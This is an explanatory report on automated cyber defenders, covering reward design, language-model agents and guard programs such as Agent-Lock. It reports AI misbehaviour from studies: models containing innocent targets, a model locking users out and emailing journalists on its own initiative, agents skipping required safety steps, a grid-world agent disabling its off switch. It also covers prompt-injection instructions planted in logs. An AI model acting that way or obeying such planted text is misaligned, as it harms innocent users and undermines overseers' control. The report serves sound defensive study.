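Learned and language-model defenders mostly fail in the same ways. A defender that learns by trial and error can overreach, just as a set of rules can, because nobody specified how much disruption its responses cause. Language models overreach too, even when they correctly identify the attacker. But they can also fail in ways that older defenders couldn't, for example by following an instruction that an attacker has planted in a log. The evidence comes from simulations and laboratories, where no real customer loses access.

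### How a defender learns from a score

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, through trial and error. At each step the agent receives a description of its surroundings, takes an action and gets a numerical reward. Training adjusts the agent to favour actions that lead to a higher total reward. *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Oesch, Austria and colleagues, 2024) explains that training takes thousands or even millions of practice rounds, so researchers use simulated networks that they can reset after each round.

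The best-known simulations come from the CAGE challenges, a series of competitions that began in 2021. CAGE 2 has 13 computers, including ordinary users' machines, business servers and an operational server that the attacker wants to disrupt. The defender sees whether the attacker has just scanned or broken into each computer, and how much control the attacker has. Each turn, the defender can do one thing, such as removing malicious software, restoring a computer to a clean state or setting up a decoy.

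*An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence* (2025) lists the penalties that make up the entire reward. The defender loses 0.1 points for each turn that a user's computer is breached, 1 point for a breached server and 10 points if the attacker disrupts the operational server. It also loses 1 point for restoring a computer, to represent the disruption to its user.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the Alan Turing Institute reviewed the field in the early years of these competitions. They found that nobody had yet put such a defender into operation. The agent that won CAGE 2 chose among only 36 of the 158 actions they counted. They also warned that an agent told only to keep malware off all systems might learn to turn them all off, as in Spafford's joke about the powered-off computer.

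### A reward with no charge for downtime

Suppose that in 20 of every 1,000 hours, an intruder will control one of the bank's servers unless the defender isolates it. The defender loses 10 points for each hour of intrusion. A detector warns of 18 of those 20 hours and raises false alarms in 10 other hours.

| Policy | Points lost to intrusion | Hours offline | Total loss if downtime is free | Total loss at 1 point per hour offline |
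|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never isolate | 200 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Isolate after an alert | 20 | 28 | 20 | 48 |
| Always isolate | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

If downtime carries no penalty, the best policy is to keep the server offline permanently, and an agent that trains for long enough will probably find it. The same is true of constantly restoring the server, if it can't serve customers while it is being restored.

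A penalty of more than about 0.02 points per hour offline is enough to make isolating the server only after an alert better than always isolating it. If the penalty exceeds about 6.4 points per hour, the best policy is never to isolate the server and to tolerate intruders.

Some recent designs do include such a penalty. *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models* (2026) penalizes the defender for each action and adds a further penalty for needless disruption, such as isolating a computer that no attacker has touched. The reward in *Ask the Expert* (2026) also reflects needless disruption, but simple agents still tend either to hesitate while an attacker moves through the network or to disrupt critical services blindly. The agent receives only an overall score, which makes it hard to learn which actions did the harm.

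### What happened when researchers changed the reward

The best comparison of rewards is by Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*. They trained 25 agents for each combination of reward and network, then tested each agent in 1,000 rounds of 100 steps.

The simpler simulator, Yawning Titan, modelled a chain of 2 to 50 computers. The attacker attacked on 90 per cent of steps and always succeeded. The defender could scan the network, restore a computer or place a decoy. One reward gave the defender a point for each step that ended with no compromised computers, with no penalty for restoring. When the attacker moved first in each step, agents trained on this reward restored a computer on all 100 steps.

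This was perfect play by the researchers' measure, because it kept the average number of compromised computers at 0.9, the lowest possible. But the measure doesn't count downtime. Agents that lost half a point for each restoration still restored a computer on 81 steps out of 100. That may be reasonable when an attack succeeds on nine steps out of ten, but a bank's servers aren't successfully attacked that often.

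The results were different in MiniCAGE, a faster version of CAGE 2, where agents penalized for restoring computers did so more often than agents that faced no penalty.

| Computers restored per 100 steps | Restoring is free | Standard reward, restoring costs 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Users' computers | 62.9 | 16.3 |
| Business servers | 3.0 | 57.4 |
| Operational server | 0.4 | 11.9 |
| All | 66.3 | 85.6 |

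Bates and colleagues explain this by the standard reward, which penalizes restoring a user's computer as much as leaving it breached for ten turns. The agents therefore mostly left these computers to the attacker. But the attacker has to go through them to reach the servers, which the agents then had to restore again and again. Agents that could restore without a penalty dealt with the attacker earlier. Since restoring a server is presumably at least as disruptive as restoring a user's computer, the agents penalized for restoring caused more disruption than those that weren't.

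Restoring a computer had some drawback for the other agents too, because they could take only one action per turn and had to neglect the rest of the computers that turn. A defender that can isolate all of the bank's 40 servers at once doesn't have this limit.

Bates and colleagues recommend simple rewards tied directly to the goal, which produced fewer compromised computers in most of their tests. But in MiniCAGE, the attacker disrupted the operational server 0.28 times per round against agents trained on the simple reward and 0.03 times against agents trained on the standard one. Simple rewards can also be too rare to learn from. In an earlier study, *Less is more?* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025), the defender moved before the attacker and had no decoys, so the network could be clean at the end of a step only if the attacker did nothing, which happened one time in ten. On a 50-computer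 network, agents rewarded only for a clean network ended up with 12.7 compromised computers on average, compared with 8.3 for agents that lost a point per compromised computer.

The order of moves also affected performance. In the 2026 study, agents trained with the most successful reward kept compromises on the 50-computer network to an average of 0.9 when the attacker always moved first. When the order was random, so that the attacker could sometimes move twice in a row, the average rose to 18, even though the agents had trained under those conditions.

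A simulation can also give a defender too much information. Oesch and colleagues note that in CAGE 2 the defender always sees the attacker's actions by default. In a real network, a detector would miss some of these actions and flag some harmless activity. A defender trained without false alarms has no reason to learn to wait for better evidence. Oesch and colleagues suggest training defenders on the output of detectors that make both kinds of error at realistic rates.

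### What a language model adds

*Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026) describes learned defenders as good at fast tactical decisions but poor at reasoning about context or coping with unfamiliar networks. A language model has general knowledge that could fill this gap. At the bank, it might infer from a support message about a customer's holiday that the login at 3:10 a.m. is probably genuine. It might also predict that isolating a payment server on payday would hurt many people, even without a rule about paydays.

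But a model that understands an attack may still respond too widely. Barnes (2026), in *OpenSec*, had four language models each respond to 40 simulated break-ins. In each one, an attacker started with a deceptive email, used stolen passwords to move between computers and tried to take data. The model had 15 steps to read logs, alerts and emails, isolate computers, block internet domains or reset users' accounts.

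| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a wrong containment | Average step of first containment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 4.1 | 3.07 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 9.0 | 3.45 |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 8.6 | 2.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 10.6 | 2.37 |

Whenever the models acted, they correctly identified the real threat, but they often acted against innocent targets too. Depending on the model, only 38 to 54 per cent of containment actions came after the model had checked trusted evidence about the target.

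The model with the fewest wrong containments also got the lowest score. The score adds a point for each correct containment, subtracts half a point for each wrong one and has no penalty for letting the attacker continue. Isolating a computer therefore raises the expected score whenever the chance that it is compromised is above one in three. Barnes also capped the penalties for wrong actions, so once a model reaches the cap, further mistakes don't lower its score. The models hadn't trained on this score, so it doesn't explain their behaviour, but a company that used it to choose a defender would favour one that overreaches. Barnes did train a small model on these kinds of rewards, and it still made a wrong containment in 70 per cent of episodes.

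The test probably exaggerates some of the problem. Barnes's instructions listed every containment tool with examples of its use, which may have encouraged the models to act, and the models date from late 2025. But every episode contained a real attack. On an ordinary day at the bank, 91 per cent of flags are wrong, so a defender that acts this readily would have many more chances to hurt innocent customers.

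A language model can also make up evidence. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, warn that agents inherit the underlying model's tendency to generate false content and can cause direct harm by acting on it. For example, the bank's defender might write in an incident summary that a server had contacted a known attacker, although no log recorded this. If it later relied on that summary, it could isolate the server because of an event that never happened. It is unclear how often defenders do this.

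### Instructions hidden in logs

A security log contains text that attackers chose, such as the web address they requested or the username they typed. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) points out that when a language model reads the log, the attacker controls part of the model's input. Instead of a username, an attacker could type a fake order from the bank's security team to treat the session as harmless. A rule that counts failed logins would still count the attempt as a failed login, but a language model might follow the order.

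The attacker could also use this method to lock out other people, by typing a message that describes a branch office as compromised and asks the defender to block it. An attacker had to fake evidence of an attack to deceive earlier autonomic systems, but a sentence might be enough to deceive a language-model defender. Xu and colleagues call a failure to separate instructions from data "instruction boundary collapse". The CAGE 2 defenders don't have this weakness because they receive a fixed set of values for each computer instead of text.

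Barnes planted such instructions in the simulated incidents. He counted an attack as successful if the model then acted against something that only the planted text had mentioned. Crude orders to ignore previous instructions worked in at most 7 per cent of cases, and complicated ones in at most 10 per cent. Instructions written to fit the incident worked in 15 to 25 per cent. A defender can't protect itself by ignoring text from attackers, because it also needs that text as evidence.

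### When "take initiative" becomes permission

In May 2025, Anthropic described how its model Claude Opus 4 behaved in test scenarios involving "egregious wrongdoing" by its users, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. When the model could run commands on a computer and its standing instructions included something like "take initiative", it frequently took drastic action, including locking users out of computer systems and sending mass emails to journalists and law enforcement.

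Anthropic also searched 414 test conversations for surprising, high-impact actions that nobody had directly requested. It found 58 for Claude Opus 4, compared with between 36 and 45 for three other Claude models. These counts cover every kind of surprising action, so they don't give a rate for lockouts. They also don't show how often such actions happen in ordinary use, because another AI system conducted the conversations with made-up tools and many of the scenarios were designed to provoke bad behaviour.

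The model wasn't working as a security defender, but a bank could easily recreate most of the conditions by giving a language model command-line access, telling it to take initiative in keeping the system secure, and showing it a session that looks like theft. Anthropic warned that this kind of intervention could misfire if the model had incomplete or misleading information. A bank's defender nearly always has incomplete information, and an attacker may be trying to mislead it.

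An older defender given the same goal would at least be limited to responses its designers had written, and the bank's defender has four. A language model with a command line can invent others, such as deleting the account of an employee it suspects. Newer models may or may not do the same in Anthropic's test. One of them, Claude Opus 4.8, was released a year later and is covered in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

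### A model in charge of commercial security software

A company might instead let a language model adjust the security software it already uses. Prinos and Brush (2026), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, tested this with Microsoft Defender XDR, a commercial product that detects and blocks attacks on computers. An automated attacker from their employer, Horizon3.ai, repeatedly tried to break into a laboratory of eight computers. Between attacks, a language model chose which of Defender's protective rules to switch on. They compared Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a smaller security model from Cisco in four pairs of trials.

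The framework limited the models to 0.66 points of changes per round. Switching on a blocking rule used 0.33 points, or 0.20 if the rule had first run in a mode that logs activity without blocking it. The difference reflects Microsoft's advice to watch a new rule for false alarms for 30 days before enforcing it. The framework also rejected any rule that wasn't in its catalogue, in case the model had made it up.

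The rules the models chose accounted for only 1.8 per cent of recorded blocks in the Claude trials and 0.7 per cent in the Cisco trials. Nearly all the others came from the product's own automated response, which the models didn't control. One of their rules, meant to stop the theft of passwords from memory, fired 55 times, mostly or entirely on ordinary Windows activity. The counts are incomplete because the product reports repeated blocks by such rules only once an hour for each process.

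The product's own responses also cut some tests short. In early trials, alerts left over from previous attacks raised the computers' risk ratings, which led the product to isolate machines and restrict user accounts. Prinos and Brush had to clear the old alerts between trials and could lift the account restrictions only by hand. Something similar could happen at the bank if alerts from a security exercise on Monday made the defender quicker to lock out staff on Tuesday.

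The automated response was also inconsistent. Two tests run two days apart with the same settings produced 111 and 991 blocking events. If a model switched on a new rule between two such tests, its analysis could easily wrongly attribute hundreds of blocked attacks to that rule. This resembles the problem of two defenders that correct each other, except that here one can't observe how the other makes its decisions.

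### Carrying on without protection

Language models can also make the opposite mistake of providing too little protection. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied ordinary assistants, rather than security defenders, on tasks that included a safety step, such as backing up a file before changing it, scanning a report before uploading it or checking access rights before querying a database. In some runs, the researchers made the service that performed the safety step fail to see whether the agent would stop, find an equivalent safeguard or carry on without one.

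The experiment covered seven models and 12 tasks. The agent continued without protection in 41 of 249 runs when the failures targeted the safety service, compared with 9 of 247 when they were placed at random. In 39 of these 50 cases the agent still finished the task, so someone who checked only the result would have noticed nothing wrong. An attacker might be able to cause such a failure without breaking into anything, for example by using up a scanning service's shared quota.

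Even when every service worked, agents went ahead without the required protection in 84 of 251 runs. The models differed widely. In runs with targeted failures, DeepSeek Flash kept the protection in all 36, while GPT-4.1 mini went without it from the start in 25 of 36.

Telling the agents about the problem didn't reliably help. In a second experiment with four models, the agents dropped the protection about as often after a clear failure message (43 of 143 runs) as after a message that the outcome was unknown (48 of 142).

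Ma and colleagues then added a program that checked every sensitive action and blocked it if the required protection was missing. They observed no unprotected actions in 576 runs with this check, compared with 97 cases in the runs without it. But blocking alone left many tasks unfinished. When services failed, GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks. When the program also gave the model another way to meet the requirement, it completed 21 of 33.

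The cause is similar to that of constant restoring. An agent that aims to finish the task may sacrifice protection, just as an agent that aims for a clean network may sacrifice availability. If the service that sends the bank's codes broke down, a language-model defender might let everyone in without a code to keep customers happy, or lock everyone out to keep the system secure.

### Old failures and new ones

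| Failure | Is it new? | Where researchers observed it |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring computers constantly | No, the defender ignores the cost of its response | Simulated network |
| Containing innocent targets along with the real one | No, the response is too wide | Simulated incidents |
| Isolating machines because of old alerts | No, the defender reacts to late evidence | Real product in a laboratory |
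| Obeying instructions in a log | Yes, older defenders didn't interpret log text as instructions | Simulated incidents |
| Locking out users after a broad instruction to take initiative | Partly, because the goal is vague as before but the model can devise its own responses | Staged conversations |
| Working around a failed safety step | Partly, because older software could also continue unprotected, but only along a route its programmers had written | Test environment with working tools |

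None of these results comes from live use, but companies already use automated defenders. According to Prinos and Brush, Microsoft's product has its automated response fully switched on by default. So customers' networks are probably already producing the evidence that the experiments lack, such as how often an automated response isolates a healthy computer and how long its users then wait to get it back.

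## How can a security goal be written so that the response stays in proportion?

A defender can weigh the harm its responses do only if people have put a value on that harm in its mandate (the goal they give it and the actions it may take). *An Artificial Intelligence Perspective on Autonomic Computing Policies* (Kephart and Walsh, 2004) distinguishes three ways of writing such instructions. Action policies specify what to do in a given situation, goal policies specify acceptable states, and utility functions assign each state a number.

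### One login under three mandates

Suppose the bank writes its mandate in each form, and the defender applies each version to the 3:10 a.m. login, which it rates as 60 per cent likely to be hostile.

The action policy might be: "If a login follows three or more wrong passwords and comes from a new device in a new country, ask for a code." This login followed four wrong passwords, so the defender asks for a code. The response is mild, and anyone at the bank could have predicted it. But a thief who enters the right password on the first attempt doesn't trigger the rule. Walsh, Tesauro and colleagues object in *Utility Functions in Autonomic Systems* that people who write such rules must know in detail how the system works, which autonomic computing was supposed to make unnecessary.

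Suppose the goal policy is that no session with more than a 5 per cent chance of being hostile may continue. The defender can comply by holding the session until a code arrives, locking the account, blocking the address or isolating the server. The goal doesn't rank these options. Walsh and colleagues note that a system with a goal policy will accept any state that is feasible and acceptable, so a program that tried isolating the server first would stop there. If a second goal is that no honest customer may lose access, no available response is certain to satisfy both.

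For the utility function, the bank could tell the defender to minimise expected loss, using the earlier figures of $5,000 for a theft, $1,000 for a wrongful lock and $1 for the time an honest customer spends entering a code. A code stops nine thieves in ten. Blocking the address costs $1,500, isolating the server costs $2,000, and either stops the theft.

| Response | Expected theft | Expected cost of the response | Total |
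|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $3,000 | $0 | $3,000 |
| Ask for a code | $300 | Less than $1 | About $300 |
| Lock the account | $0 | $400 | $400 |
| Block the address | $0 | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Isolate the server | $0 | $2,000 | $2,000 |

The defender asks for a code, as it did under the action policy, but its choice now depends on the evidence. If p is the chance that the session is hostile, the expected loss is 500p + (1 − p) for a code and 1,000(1 − p) for a lock. The two are equal when p is about 67 per cent, and above that the defender locks the account. When p is below about 1 in 4,500, even a code would add more expected loss than it prevents, so the defender does nothing.

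### Values that change with what is at stake

A proportionate response also depends on how much could be lost. Suppose a thief would empty the account. At a 60 per cent chance of theft, asking for a code leaves an expected loss of 6 per cent of the balance, while locking the account still costs $400. The defender should therefore lock accounts holding more than about $6,700 and ask for a code on the rest.

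Salehie, Pasquale and colleagues built a system that makes this kind of adjustment and described it in *Requirements-Driven Adaptive Security* (2012). Engineers first describe the assets and their values, the system's goals, and the threats. They then combine these, largely by hand, into a network of causes and effects. If an asset becomes more valuable, the threat to it grows, and so does the estimated risk. A countermeasure reduces a weakness but may also make the system slower or harder to use. Whenever an asset's value changes, a program uses the network to score every combination of countermeasures and picks the best.

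In a simulation of a mobile phone, the program chose an iris scan when the phone held both card details and a lot of call credit. When the credit fell, it switched to a fingerprint, which was easier to use. When the owner removed the card details, it turned off encryption and all authentication, even with the credit at its highest, and kept only a blacklist for text messages. Salehie and colleagues considered these choices reasonable but didn't test them against attacks. An owner who worries about theft might well want a PIN on a phone with a lot of credit.

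Market value can also be a poor measure of harm. Under the bank's rule, a $200 account gets the lighter protection, even though the $200 may be all its owner has for food that month. The bank could correct this by valuing a loss by its effect on the customer, if it knew enough about the customer.

### The same attack under different priorities

*Architecture-Based Self-Protection* (Schmerl, Cámara and colleagues, 2014) studies how a defender's choices change with its owner's priorities. Its example is Znn, a model news site also used in *Architecture-Based Self-Protecting Software Systems* (Yuan, Malek and colleagues, 2013). Attackers flood the site with requests, and the defender has three strategies. It can absorb the flood by adding servers and sending simpler pages, eliminate it by blocking some clients and limiting how fast others can send requests, or challenge clients to prove they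 are human and log in again.

The defender predicts four results of each strategy: the response time for honest clients, the percentage of clients that are malicious, the cost of running servers, and "annoyance", meaning the disruptive side effects of the response. In one example, a strategy cuts the share of malicious clients from 90 to 10 per cent but raises annoyance from 0 to 50. The defender converts each result into a score, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the weighted scores.

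Schmerl and colleagues calculated which strategy it would choose in every combination of response time and malicious share in their model.

| Main priority | Absorb | Eliminate | Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few malicious clients | 12% | 49% | 39% |
| A good experience for honest clients | 27% | 49% | 24% |
| Low cost | 15% | 72% | 12% |

Moving from the first priority to the second doubled the weight on annoyance, from 15 to 30 per cent, but the defender still chose to eliminate clients in about half of the states. The weight on response time also doubled, and blocking some clients makes the site faster for the others. When cost mattered most, the defender chose the harshest strategy in 72 per cent of states, because blocking a client is cheaper than adding a server. A bank that sets its defender to save money may therefore unintentionally cause more lockouts.

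The model predicted an improvement in every state, but it measured improvement with the same weights that the defender used to choose, so the prediction can't show that the weights were right. Schmerl and colleagues also ran a live test. The attack raised response times from about 2 seconds to over 10, and the defender brought them back to about 2. The test had only one honest client and two attackers, so it couldn't show how many honest clients such a defender would block.

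### Getting the numbers from people

People find the weights hard to state, but some may already exist. IBM Research (2011) lists service agreements as a source of utility functions, along with simple templates and methods for drawing out people's preferences. If the bank has promised to compensate a shop for every hour its payments are down, the agreement already puts a price on that harm, though the price may be too low.

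For other harms, people can compare cases instead of naming a price. If a manager would accept five wrongful locks to prevent one $5,000 theft but wouldn't accept ten, the manager judges that a wrongful lock costs between $500 and $1,000.

The bank may not need even that much precision. At 60 per cent, a lock costs 0.4 times the harm of a wrongful lock, and a code costs about $300. The two are equal when the harm is about $750, so the manager only has to decide whether stranding a traveller is worse than losing $750. For any harm between $400 and $4,000, the defender would choose a code or a lock and never isolate the server. Engineers can run this check for each common situation and ask people only about the values that change the decision.

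The questions should also be about things people understand. Walsh and colleagues argue that administrators should put a value on the service users receive, such as a page that loads quickly, and that the system should work out what this implies for its servers. In their prototype data centre, a program for each application calculated the value to that application of each possible number of servers, and a central program divided the servers to get the highest total value. At the bank, such a calculation would show that losing a tenth server on payday does far more harm than losing the first.

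However, choosing how to combine risks also involves a value judgement. Salehie and colleagues could define the phone's total risk as the largest of its separate risks or as their average. In two of their three scenarios, using the largest led to stronger protection and so less convenience. An owner who approved every weight could easily overlook that choice.

### Limits that no benefit can outweigh

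A utility function can justify almost any response if the estimated benefit is large enough, and the estimate may be wrong. The bank can guard against this by adding hard limits.

| Limit | How the bank might write it |
|---|---|
| A floor on availability | Keep at least 31 of the 40 servers running on payday |
| Protected assets | Never isolate the password server |
| A budget of disruptive actions | Lock at most 20 accounts and isolate at most two servers an hour |
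| A preference for reversible responses | Never wipe a server if disconnecting it would also stop the intruder |
| An expiry time | End every block after 30 minutes unless there is fresh evidence for it |

A limit differs from a heavy penalty because no estimate of loss, however large, can outweigh it. Suppose the bank charges the defender $100,000 for each server below the floor of 31. A faulty detector then reports a 60 per cent chance of a $1 million theft that the defender could prevent by isolating a tenth server. The expected saving is $600,000, so the defender would accept the penalty and isolate the server, even if the penalty were $500,000. With a limit, the defender discards every option that would breach the floor before it compares the rest.

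The drawback of this certainty is that a limit applies regardless of the stakes, even when the estimate is right. A limit can also be impossible to meet. If a power failure has already taken ten servers out of service, the bank is below its floor whatever the defender does, so the mandate needs a fallback, such as allowing only responses that remove no more capacity. Limits work best on things the defender controls directly. It can count the servers it isolates, so it can keep to a limit on that number. But a rule that no response may ever cause an outage would forbid nearly every response, since almost any action has some tiny chance of causing one.

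A budget limits the damage from mistakes in the utility function. In the earlier example, somebody entered $50 instead of $1,000 as the cost of a wrongful lock, and the defender wrongly locked 2,000 accounts a day at an average loss of $700 each. With a budget of 20 locks an hour, it could lock at most 480 accounts a day, and the daily loss would fall from $1.4 million to at most $336,000.

The same budget would be expensive during a real attack. When thieves tried 10,000 sessions with stolen passwords in one day, the detector flagged 9,900 of them. With the budget, the defender would soon run out of locks and rely on codes. About 950 thieves would get past the codes and steal about $4.7 million, whereas locking every flagged account would have cost only about $1 million in wrongful locks. An attacker could also use up the budget with a burst of decoys. The bank could reduce this problem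 by calling in a person when the budget runs low, and by giving mild responses such as codes a much larger budget than locks.

Expiry times limit the harm from mistakes that nobody notices. But before lifting a block, the defender still has to count the attempts that the block stopped.

*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, a conceptual work by Goujon (2026) of IBM France, goes beyond preferring reversible responses and requires every autonomous action to be authorised, audited and reversible. This is a good rule for servers, but reversing an action may not undo the harm it caused people, such as a traveller who missed a flight because their account was locked.

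### Penalising lost options

All of these limits require someone to anticipate the harm. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposes a method that doesn't require this, called attainable utility preservation. The method is based on the idea that harmful actions tend to interfere with many goals at once. Breaking a vase, for example, interferes with every goal that involves the vase. An agent that avoids changing how well it could achieve a range of other goals may therefore also avoid damaging the goal its designers should have given it.

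The designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total future reward the agent could earn on auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued only that goal. The penalty compares this with doing nothing for one step and adds up the differences:

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

The agent's reward for an action is then its ordinary reward minus λ × penalty / scale. The scale is the total the agent could earn on the auxiliary goals after doing nothing, and λ sets how cautious the agent is.

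Turner and colleagues penalised gains as well as losses because an agent that disables its own off switch gains the ability to pursue almost any goal. They tested the method in five small grid worlds, each with a tempting side effect, such as pushing a crate into a corner where it can't be retrieved. With 30 random auxiliary goals, an agent that planned several steps ahead avoided the side effect in all five worlds. An agent that compared only the next step disabled its off switch, because the consequences came later. When λ was above 1, the agent never reached its own goal.

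Suppose one of the bank defender's auxiliary goals earns a point for every minute that a particular server handles payments, and each minute of delay reduces the value of future points by 0.4 per cent, the discount Turner and colleagues used per step. If the defender does nothing, it could earn 1/0.004, or 250 points. If it isolates the server, it could reconnect it a minute later and earn 249. If it wipes the server and needs eight hours to rebuild it, it could earn only about 36. As a share of the 250 points, the penalty is 0.4 per cent for isolating the server and 85 per cent for wiping it. The method therefore strongly discourages the irreversible response without anyone having to forbid it.

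But the method does little to discourage a long outage. It protects the ability to restore the service but gives the defender no reason to use that ability. Once the server is offline, leaving it there counts as doing nothing and carries no penalty, even if payments stay down all day. Reconnecting the server carries a small penalty because it changes by one point what the defender can achieve.

The penalty may also discourage the defender from doing its job. In one of the grid worlds, the agent passes the test by not interfering with a pallet that is already moving towards a person. An attack is also a change already under way. If the defender predicts that a worm will disable all 40 servers, it incurs a large penalty for stopping the worm, because doing so greatly changes what the defender can achieve compared with doing nothing. Penalizing only losses in what the defender can achieve would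 solve this, but in the grid worlds the agent that counted only losses disabled its off switch.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) lists three further limitations. The designer has to calculate the Q-values for every auxiliary goal, has no principled way to choose λ, and gets no guarantee about how often the agent will do harm. The paper's own method raises λ during use after a harmful outcome and lowers it slightly after a harmless one, to keep the long-run rate of harm below a target. With a target of 1 per cent, it would take 99 harmless decisions to reverse the increase in λ from one wrongful lock. However, the bank would need to know which locks were wrongful, and it often finds out only when a customer complains.

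For the bank, attainable utility preservation is probably most useful for choosing between responses that the utility function rates about equally. It can't replace a penalty for the hours customers spend without service.

### Checking a language model's proposals

A language model may ignore limits written in its instructions, so a separate program has to enforce them. *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC* (Addington, February 2026) describes such a program, called Agent-Lock. The model can't act directly, so it submits each proposal in a fixed format that names the action, the target, the evidence and a way to undo the action. Agent-Lock checks the proposal against fixed rules and a register of the organisation's machines, then allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person.

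One rule blocks any disruptive action against the most critical machines, such as those that control logins, regardless of the model's input. Another rejects high-impact actions based on weak evidence, such as log text that an outsider could have written. The design also limits the number of disruptive actions, checks that no series of actions will cut off monitoring or logins, and refers decisions to a person after more than three medium-risk actions within a minute. It gives emergency rules an expiry time.

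Addington tested it five times on each of 50 synthetic cases. Twenty represented real threats, 15 represented unusual but harmless activity, and 15 were adversarial, containing either instructions planted in logs or forged evidence against the organisation's own machines.

| Outcome | Model alone | Fixed format only | Agent-Lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct response to a real threat | 98% | 96% | 94% |
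| Wrong or destructive action in a harmless case | 14% | 10% | 0% |
| Wrong or destructive action in an adversarial case | 22% | 18% | 0% |

Agent-Lock stopped every wrong action in the test and blocked only 6 per cent of the valid responses. The fixed format alone did little to prevent wrong actions, because a harmful order can be correctly formatted. Checking a proposal took an average of 54 milliseconds, while the model took 2 to 5 seconds to produce one.

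The evidence is weaker than the zeros make it seem. Each zero comes from 75 runs of only 15 cases. Even if the runs were independent, a true error rate of up to about 4 per cent could still produce no errors in 75 runs. The model was GPT-4, which is several generations old, so a current model might make fewer mistakes without Agent-Lock and gain less from it. The experiment tested only the checks on individual proposals, so the quotas and the checks on series of actions remain untested.

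One result is also hard to reconcile with the others. When Addington turned off the check on evidence, planted instructions succeeded in 8 of the 10 cases that contained them. Those 8 are more than half of the 15 adversarial cases, yet the model with no protection went wrong in only 22 per cent of runs.

Addington also proved that Agent-Lock will never take a disruptive action against a critical machine, as long as an attacker has altered at most one log record per decision, approved actions have no unexpected side effects, and the register labels every critical machine correctly. The proof is simple because the rule depends only on the register, not the log. If the bank's register lists the password server as an ordinary machine, the guarantee doesn't cover it.

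### Harms that nobody listed

Addington acknowledges that a missing rule leaves a gap. The sample code published for protecting critical machines prevents a defender from shutting a machine down or isolating it. On its own, it would still let the defender stop the program that checks passwords, which would lock out customers just as effectively. Turner and colleagues likewise assumed that designers can't specify every relevant constraint in advance.

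The best approach is to list what the defender may do instead of what it may not. The bank's defender is allowed only four responses, so it can't delete an employee's account even if nobody thought to forbid that. General limits also help. With a budget of two isolations an hour, an important server that nobody recognised as important is safe once the defender has isolated two others in that hour. Neither measure removes the problem, because a permitted action within the budget can still hit the wrong target.

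### A server that the defender can't touch

A rule that stops the defender from isolating the password server also protects an intruder who gets into it. In the earlier worm example, isolating that server lost 31 server-hours but prevented an expected loss of 562, so the rule would leave the bank 531 server-hours worse off.

Agent-Lock makes this worse by treating any machine that isn't in the register as critical, in case somebody forgot to list an important server. But if an intruder plugs a laptop into the bank's network, the laptop is also unlisted, so the defender can't isolate it.

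The bank can avoid much of this by protecting the service instead of the machine. The rule could be that customers must always be able to log in, similar to Agent-Lock's planned check that logins and monitoring stay reachable. The defender could then isolate the laptop at once, because no customer depends on it, and the password server as soon as a standby had taken over. The standby would also have to be free of the intruder, which is far from certain if both machines run the same software.

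Without a clean standby, the defender can still respond more narrowly, for example by cutting the password server's connections to everything except the login service, or by cancelling the account the intruder is using. The bank could also write an exception in advance that allows the defender to isolate the server when two independent detectors report a worm spreading from it. The worm in the example doubles every two minutes, which leaves little time to ask for permission. An attacker could try to trigger the exception, but fooling two detectors is harder than fooling one.

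## Can stability be shown before deployment?

A defender with a well-written goal can still oscillate if its evidence arrives late. The bank wants to rule this out before letting the defender act on real customers. Engineers call a system stable if it returns to the desired state after a disturbance. They can prove that a simple defender is stable with a few lines of algebra. The proofs get harder as the defender gains more modes and freedom, and hardly any exist for language models.

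### One filter, with and without delay

In the earlier example, a filter blocks connections before they reach the login servers. The error at minute t, e(t), is the number of connections per second above the level the bank wants. Each minute, the defender adjusts the filter in proportion to the error. The overall gain, g, is the number of connections this removes for each connection of error. It depends on how far the defender adjusts the filter and how much traffic each adjustment removes.

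If the readings are up to date, the defender removes g × e(t) connections, so

e(t + 1) = e(t) − g × e(t) = (1 − g) × e(t)

The error changes by a factor of 1 − g each minute. It shrinks toward zero if this factor is between −1 and 1, so the defender is stable for any g between 0 and 2. When g is between 1 and 2, the defender overshoots every minute, but by less each time.

If each reading is a minute old, the defender corrects the previous error instead:

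e(t + 1) = e(t) − g × e(t − 1)

To find out whether this error dies away, try a solution in which each minute multiplies it by a fixed number z. Then e(t − 1), e(t) and e(t + 1) are in the ratio 1 : z : z², and the equation becomes

z² − z + g = 0, so z = (1 ± √(1 − 4g)) / 2

For g between 0 and 1/4, both values of z are real numbers between 0 and 1, so the error shrinks without oscillating. Above 1/4, the formula takes the square root of a negative number, so the two values are complex and the error swings above and below zero. The two values are equal in size and their product is g, so each has size √g. The swings shrink if g is below 1, repeat forever if it is exactly 1, and grow if it is above 1.

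A gain of exactly 1 produces the six-minute cycle described earlier, in which the load swung between 50 and 90 per cent. One minute of delay halves the range of stable gains. Preventing swings entirely requires a gain of 1/4 or less.

Each case in the table starts with an error of 100 and no earlier error. A negative error means the filter is turning away customers the servers have room for.

| Minute | No delay, g = 1.5 | Delay, g = 1.5 | Delay, g = 0.5 | Delay, g = 0.25 |
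|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | −50 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 25 | −50 | 50 | 75 |
| 3 | −12.5 | −200 | 0 | 50 |
| 4 | 6.3 | −125 | −25 | 31.3 |
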